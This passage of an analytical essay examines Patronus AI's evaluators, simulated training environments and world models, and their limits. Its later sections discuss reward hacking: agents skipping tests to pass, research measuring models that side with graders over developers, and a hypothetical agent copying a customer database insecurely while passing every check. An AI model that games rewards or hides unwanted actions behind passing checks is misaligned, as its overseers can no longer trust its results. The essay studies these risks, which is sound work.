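Here p is the true share of bad answers, f is the share flagged, a is the share of bad answers the evaluator catches, and b is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. In the example, p = (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is correct. But the company can learn a and b only by having people grade a sample, and it can't use the formula to identify which of the 925 flags are false.

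The problem gets worse as models improve. If only 1 per cent of the answers are bad, the same evaluator catches 90 bad answers and wrongly flags 495 good ones, so about 15 per cent of its flags are right.

Real evaluators show the same pattern. In the safety study, Vidgen and colleagues tested five automated graders on the responses people had labelled. The best was GPT-4 with a specially written prompt, which correctly classified 95 per cent of the unsafe responses and 88 per cent of the safe ones. Across all 3,000 responses, roughly two-thirds of its flags would be correct. But all 200 of Claude 2.1's responses were safe, and at the same error rate GPT-4 would wrongly flag about 24 of them. Another grader, Google's Perspective API, detected only 18 per cent of the unsafe responses.

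Lynx's results need similar care. Ravi and colleagues tested it on HaluBench, a collection of about 15,000 examples from six datasets, where the larger Lynx averaged 87.4 per cent accuracy and GPT-4o 86.5. They wrote that Lynx was the most accurate on every task, but their own results put GPT-4o ahead on two of the six:

| Dataset (accuracy, per cent) | GPT-4o | Llama 3, 70B | Lynx, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
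| HaluEval | 87.9 | 87.0 | 88.4 |
| RAGTruth | 84.3 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| FinanceBench | 85.3 | 72.7 | 81.4 |
| DROP | 84.3 | 69.4 | 86.4 |
| CovidQA | 95.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| PubMedQA | 82.1 | 82.6 | 90.4 |

Lynx's clearest leads over GPT-4o are on DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA. The altered answers in those tests came from the same source datasets and the same GPT-4o method as examples in Lynx's training data. This similarity between test and training data is a weakness that Qian's fairness work at Meta shared. Lynx's average lead of 0.9 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. Experts who checked 200 of the constructed examples agreed with the labels on 94 per cent of them.

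RAGTruth is the most realistic of the six, because language models wrote its responses and people then annotated them. Only 160 of its 900 test examples contain hallucinations, whereas half the examples in the sets built with altered answers do. An evaluator that passed everything in RAGTruth would be right 82.2 per cent of the time, which is better than Lynx's 80.2. Lynx is still more useful, since an evaluator that passes everything catches no hallucinations, but we can't tell from its accuracy how many of the 160 it caught. Fine-tuning Llama 3 again with 2,000 more RAGTruth examples raised the score to 85.8 per cent. Evaluators apparently benefit from training on real mistakes as well as invented ones, and people had to find and label the real ones first.

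Later research has found the same unevenness. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) compared Lynx with four other kinds of evaluator on six applications. Some evaluators consistently detected incorrect answers, while others barely beat chance on some datasets. The study also found annotation errors in parts of HaluBench. The best performer was a product of Cleanlab, the company that hosts the study's code, so the ranking of the products deserves some suspicion. The variation from one dataset to another is more believable, since Ravi and colleagues' results also show it. *AgenticRAG* (2026) still backed up its automated grading of FinanceBench answers with a manual review.

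Kannappan acknowledged to VentureBeat that measuring language models automatically is "really difficult" because their range of possible behaviour is so wide. But he said Patronus could still catch mistakes "in a very reliable and scalable way that manual testing fundamentally cannot".

He is right about scale. In the example with 10,000 answers, a person who reads only the 925 flagged ones will find 450 of the 500 hallucinations while reading less than a tenth of the answers. "Very reliable" is harder to defend, because an evaluator that does well on medical abstracts may do badly on a company's contracts, and the company won't know until people have graded some answers about those contracts by hand. Errors matter most when nobody reviews the flags. In the same example, a company that let the evaluator block answers automatically would withhold 475 good answers and still send out 50 bad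 ones.

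## The case for simulated environments over fixed tests

The founders' early tests mostly judged one answer to one question. An agent may have to read a customer's complaint, search the code, edit two files and check its work, and the customer may change the request halfway through. In December 2025, Kannappan said that benchmarks measure isolated abilities and miss the interruptions and context switching of real work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI's debuts Generative Simulators to support continuous evolution and improvement* (2025). In June 2026, he told reporters that benchmarks can't show whether an agent can "recover from failure or operate reliably across long, unpredictable workflows", SiliconANGLE reported.

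Kannappan and Qian concluded that developers should train and test agents in simulated workplaces that change as the agents improve. This goes further than their position in 2023, when they wanted to measure models and leave it to others to improve them.

### Fixed tests run out

A fixed test stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones get almost everything right, which can now happen within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

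That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79, so the test can still distinguish between models on that set-up. The 30-point gap between the two set-ups also shows how much a score depends on the software around the model.

ARC-AGI-3 supports the founders' claim that benchmarks saturate, but it complicates their case for simulated environments because it is already interactive. Its tasks are small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. Interaction alone kept the test hard for about eight months. The founders' case therefore has to rest on environments that keep changing, because a fixed collection of simulations would saturate like any other benchmark.

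### How small errors add up

Qian's argument about long tasks is that small errors compound. If an agent has a chance e of ruining the task at each step, its chance of getting through n steps is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, its chance of completing a 100-step task is P = 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. It would fail almost two tasks in three, even though it looks nearly perfect on single steps.

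Kannappan said in a statement published by Patronus AI that agents will need the equivalent of "five nines". Engineers use the phrase for software that is available 99.999 per cent of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. He doesn't say whether the figure should apply to each step or to the whole task. At five nines per step, an agent would complete 99.9 per cent of its 100-step tasks. To complete 99.999 per cent of them, it could make only one fatal error in every ten million steps, rather than one in every 100,000.

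Even 99.999 per cent reliability per step isn't enough for the longest tasks Kannappan has in mind. He wants environments where an agent can run for ten weeks, according to The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026). An agent taking one step a minute would take about 100,000 steps in that time, and its chance of success would again be roughly 36 per cent.

All these sums treat every error as fatal. An agent that notices and repairs a share r of its errors has an effective error rate of e(1 − r), which changes the result a great deal:

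| Errors repaired (1 per cent error rate) | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90 per cent | 90% | 37% |
| 99 per cent | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. It is probably easier, since a coding agent can run the tests and see that something broke. But some errors can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account, and repairs take extra steps in which the agent can make new mistakes. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, while real ones tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the task at step 3 will keep misunderstanding it in later steps.

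So "five nines" is more a slogan than a specification. Kannappan makes a better argument when he complains that benchmarks neglect recovery, and the table gives a reason to agree with him.

### What agents get wrong

Kannappan and Qian co-wrote two papers in 2025 on how agents fail in practice. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025) presents 148 traces, which are step-by-step logs of agents searching the web for answers or fixing software bugs. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace.

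They sorted the errors into three categories: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The last includes problems such as a missing password or a service that refuses further requests. In one trace, an agent's stated plan was to hand a task to a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. In another, the agent printed the first 20 characters of a list of files when it needed the list itself.

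The annotators rated the second mistake as low impact, which matters for Qian's arithmetic. The traces contain 1,987 recorded operations, and 575 of them, or 29 per cent, have at least one error. If every error were fatal, a run of 13 operations, about the average here, would succeed roughly once in a hundred tries. The researchers had added restrictions, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke mistakes, so the error rate is higher than normal. Even so, a step with an error clearly doesn't always ruin the task, and Qian's formula should count only the steps that do.

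The researchers then asked language models to find the errors. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent on a strict measure that required identifying both the type of error and its location. The low score supports the founders' programme but is also a problem for it, because an automated grader has to read such traces if people can't. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old, and later systems split the task into steps. *TraceSIR* (2026) compresses a long trace, then passes it to separate agents for diagnosis and reporting, though its quality still depends on the underlying models.

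The second paper, *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), deals with changing information. It uses 47 simulated histories of software teams, spread over the chat service Slack, the ticketing service Linear and a code repository. The average history has 40 events over about five weeks, and includes distractions and messages that contradict each other. An agent has to look things up with tools, and it gets its questions one at a time so that it can't plan for later ones. In one case, a colleague mentions an import error "around lines 180-200" of a file, and the agent has to work out from the repository that nine files import a particular package.

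OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 60 per cent correct. Length can't fully explain the errors, because the events in an average history total only about 4,000 tokens, a few pages of text. The agents kept rereading tickets, conversations and code they had already seen. Adding a commercial memory tool, either Zep or Mem0, didn't help them use the information effectively and led to more redundant tool calls.

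*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) isolates part of this difficulty using 234 scenarios. It uses "state drift" to mean that an agent has the relevant fact in front of it but acts on an outdated or incomplete version. A better search tool wouldn't fix that, so Kannappan seems right that changing requirements test an agent in a distinct way. MEMTRACK is still a fixed set of 47 cases that anyone can download. It shows that simulated workplaces reveal new faults, but not whether the workplaces need to adapt.

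### Generative Simulators

The argument for adapting is stronger in training than in testing. Many developers train agents with GRPO, in which an agent attempts the same task several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing. It has the most to learn from when four succeed and four fail.

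An environment of fixed difficulty becomes less useful as the agent improves. Patronus launched Generative Simulators in December 2025 to prevent this. The software generates a task, the conditions around it and a way to check the result. After each attempt, a component called the curriculum adjuster changes the next tasks based on how the agent behaved, making them harder or adding an interruption or a new rule.

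In a hypothetical example, an agent has learned to fix bugs reliably. While it is fixing one bug, the simulator might have a colleague report a more urgent one, and reward the agent only if it fixes the urgent bug first and then returns to the original. Qian told SiliconANGLE that "true value" comes when a coding agent can break up a complex task, handle distractions, agree on priorities with teammates and verify its own work.

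Patronus also announced a training technique called Open Recursive Self-Improvement, which is more modest as described than its name suggests. Agents improve through feedback without a full retraining cycle between attempts. Glider, the evaluator from 2024, grades the agents, and another Patronus model, Percival, looks for the steps that went wrong and suggests fixes. Any weakness in those two models will affect what the agents learn.

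### Digital World Models

A simulator still needs a world to put the agent in. Programmers can build a working copy of a company's software, but this takes time for every new application. A world model is a substitute that predicts how the software would respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a rival project, defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the agent's next observation from everything so far:

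ô₍t+1₎ = f(c, o₍≤t₎, a₍≤t₎)

Here c is the set of instructions, o₍≤t₎ is what the agent has observed up to step t, a₍≤t₎ is what it has done, and ô₍t+1₎ is the predicted response. If an agent types a command to refund an order, the model writes the reply that a shop's system would probably give, so no shop or database has to exist.

Patronus previewed its own version, the Digital World Model, in June 2026. Deshpande published the method the following month in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026). Most language models write from left to right, which suits prose better than it suits the state of a computer system. A delivery record may list the service and fee before the arrival date, even though the date limits which services are possible. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and can fill them in any order. In Deshpande's example,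 it takes the arrival date as given, fills in the depot and then uses the depot to complete the earlier fields.

Deshpande trained such models on 239,403 records of agents at work in nine environments, then used the simulated worlds to train small agents. On three environments not in the world models' training data, these agents gained up to 47 percentage points over agents that had no such training. That comparison doesn't show that training in a simulated world works as well as training in a real one. Four human judges rated the simulations highly, with averages of up to 4.25 out of 5 for realism and 4.75 for usefulness in training.

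The company's own comparison is harder to interpret. In Patronus AI's *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World’s Intelligence*, its model beats two frontier models on coding, dialogue, research and general tool use, and comes last on graphical interfaces. But at least seven of the eleven benchmarks named there are also sources of training data in Deshpande's paper. The dialogue score, where Patronus had its biggest lead, comes entirely from one of those seven. The previewed model probably learned from the same data, which would have given it an advantage on those benchmarks. Lynx and FairBERTa had a similar advantage in their tests.

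Coming last on graphical interfaces is a serious weakness, because much office work happens on screens designed for people to look at and click.

The company and its investors compare this work with Waymo, which can't drive every road and so simulates rare hazards for its driverless cars. Patronus AI argues that simulating the digital world is the bigger problem because driving is one task and agents have countless ones. The comparison also shows a weakness in the approach, because the physics of braking is the same in every city, whereas two shops may have completely different refund rules and may change them next week. A world model that guesses those rules wrongly is hallucinating, which is the fault Patronus set out to catch in 2023, and an agent trained inside it will learn the wrong rules.

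### Do changing environments stop reward hacking?

Qian argues that reward hacking is harder to sustain when the environment keeps changing. This is plausible for a particular trick. For example, an agent that has learned to pass by marking difficult tests as "skip" gains nothing once the simulator counts skipped tests as failures. Reward hacking is a well-established danger. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

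A recent theoretical argument appears to point the other way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that.

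Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training attempts. With 10 environments, an agent gets 100 attempts in each to learn the particular skill or trick that earns reward there, but with 500 environments it gets only two. Finding out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000 attempts either way, so variety gives that habit an advantage over narrower ones. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis.

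Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure this tendency. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (use of the style when the grader likes it) − (use of the style when the grader dislikes it)

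If the first copy used the style 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against the developer matters because a model that merely tends to please everyone would otherwise look like a reward-seeker.

The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. Whether the late version broke a promise to a supervisor varied greatly with what it believed the grader rewarded. The method also produced a sensible result on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. That model's gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

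This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run. It also doesn't test variety, because the researchers compared earlier and later versions. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such change.

Qian and van der Weij are mostly making different claims, hers about particular exploits and his about the motive that training strengthens. Højmark and colleagues stress that exploits and reward-seeking don't imply each other, since a model can skip tests out of habit without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well while good behaviour earns the reward. Changing environments could therefore reduce the number of exploits while making reward-seeking more common.

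The two claims conflict if someone takes Qian's as a general solution. A reward-seeker can look for a new loophole in each new environment, so it doesn't depend on old ones. A simulator that writes its own tasks and checks will presumably produce some flawed ones. If the curriculum adjuster treats a successful hack as a skill, it will make the tasks harder without closing the loophole. A fall in visible hacking would also be weak evidence of improvement, since it could mean that the model has become better at predicting what its graders look for. A fair test would keep the amount of computing fixed, vary the number of environments, and measure both the hacks and the grader gap.

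Qian is aware of dangers beyond reward hacking. The summary of her April 2026 interview with Solomon and Cahana lists deception and misalignment alongside it among the stakes.

### Work that is hard to check

Patronus currently focuses on finance and software engineering, where a program can check whether the code runs or the figures add up. Kannappan has acknowledged that many other areas of work are "very hard to verify" or can't be verified at all, The Next Web reported. Examples include advising a grieving customer and planning entry into a new market, where it may take years to learn whether the plan was right.

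For such work the reward has to come from people, who are slow, or from an evaluator model, which makes mistakes. Those mistakes do more harm in training than in testing. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad answers. A company that tests one bad answer has a 5 per cent chance of being misled. If the evaluator's errors are independent, an agent that produces 20 bad answers during training has a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). The training then reinforces whatever made that answer pass. Over many rounds the agent may get better at producing bad answers that pass than at doing the job.

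Checks on the final result can fail in finance and software too. Patronus AI describes its mission as understanding cases where a model "technically finishes the task and does something no one wanted along the way", and these checks miss such cases. An agent might copy the customer database to an insecure server, then fix a bug and pass every test. Someone has to anticipate this and write a check for it, or read the trace, the task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 per cent.

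Kannappan's admission therefore limits the case for simulated environments more than he suggests. They are a good way to train and test AI on tasks whose requirements someone can write down completely. For other tasks, making the environments longer and more varied doesn't provide a reliable way to judge the results.

### Testing the labs and selling to them

In 2023 the founders said the industry needed an unbiased third party "akin to Moody's", the credit-rating agency. By June 2026, virtually every frontier lab was a customer, according to Glenn Solomon, a Patronus investor quoted in The Next Web. Patronus AI says it now also turns its findings into "the training data that moves model capabilities forward".

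The founders present this as a continuation of the same mission. On her website, Qian writes that the company makes evaluations and environments "to steer AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and calls scalable oversight the most important problem people must solve in their lifetimes. The reasoning is that nobody can read everything an agent does over ten weeks, so people need simulated worlds where failures show up before the agent reaches a real company. Only the labs can retrain their models, and Solomon and Cahana add that a better model benefits every application built on it, so Patronus can do more good by helping the labs than by warning their customers one at a time.

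That is a reasonable argument for selling environments to labs, but a much weaker one for trusting the seller to remain an unbiased judge. Patronus now has a financial interest in pleasing the companies whose models it would rate, and in those models doing well after training on its data. The comparison with Moody's therefore fits in a way the founders probably did not intend. Moody's is paid mainly by the issuers whose debt it rates, and critics blamed that arrangement for the high ratings it gave to mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

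Patronus's environments are also open to a technical objection that Kannappan himself raised about public benchmarks. He complained in 2023 that the benchmarks were little use because developers trained on them. If a lab trains on Patronus's environments, and Patronus then tests the model in similar ones, a high score has the same defect. Patronus could avoid much of this problem by keeping separate environments and staff for testing, and by publishing results that customers can't veto. It didn't mention any such separation in its June 2026 funding announcement.

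The conflict matters less if nobody relies on Patronus for public evaluations. Kannappan says its main competitors are the labs' internal evaluation teams. An outside supplier with many customers is probably freer than an employee to report bad news. But a supplier that privately helps each lab find faults does a different job from a rating agency, whose ratings are for people outside the company. More capable agents will also take on longer tasks with less supervision, so training data that improves them increases the work of overseeing them unless the methods for checking them improve at least as fast.
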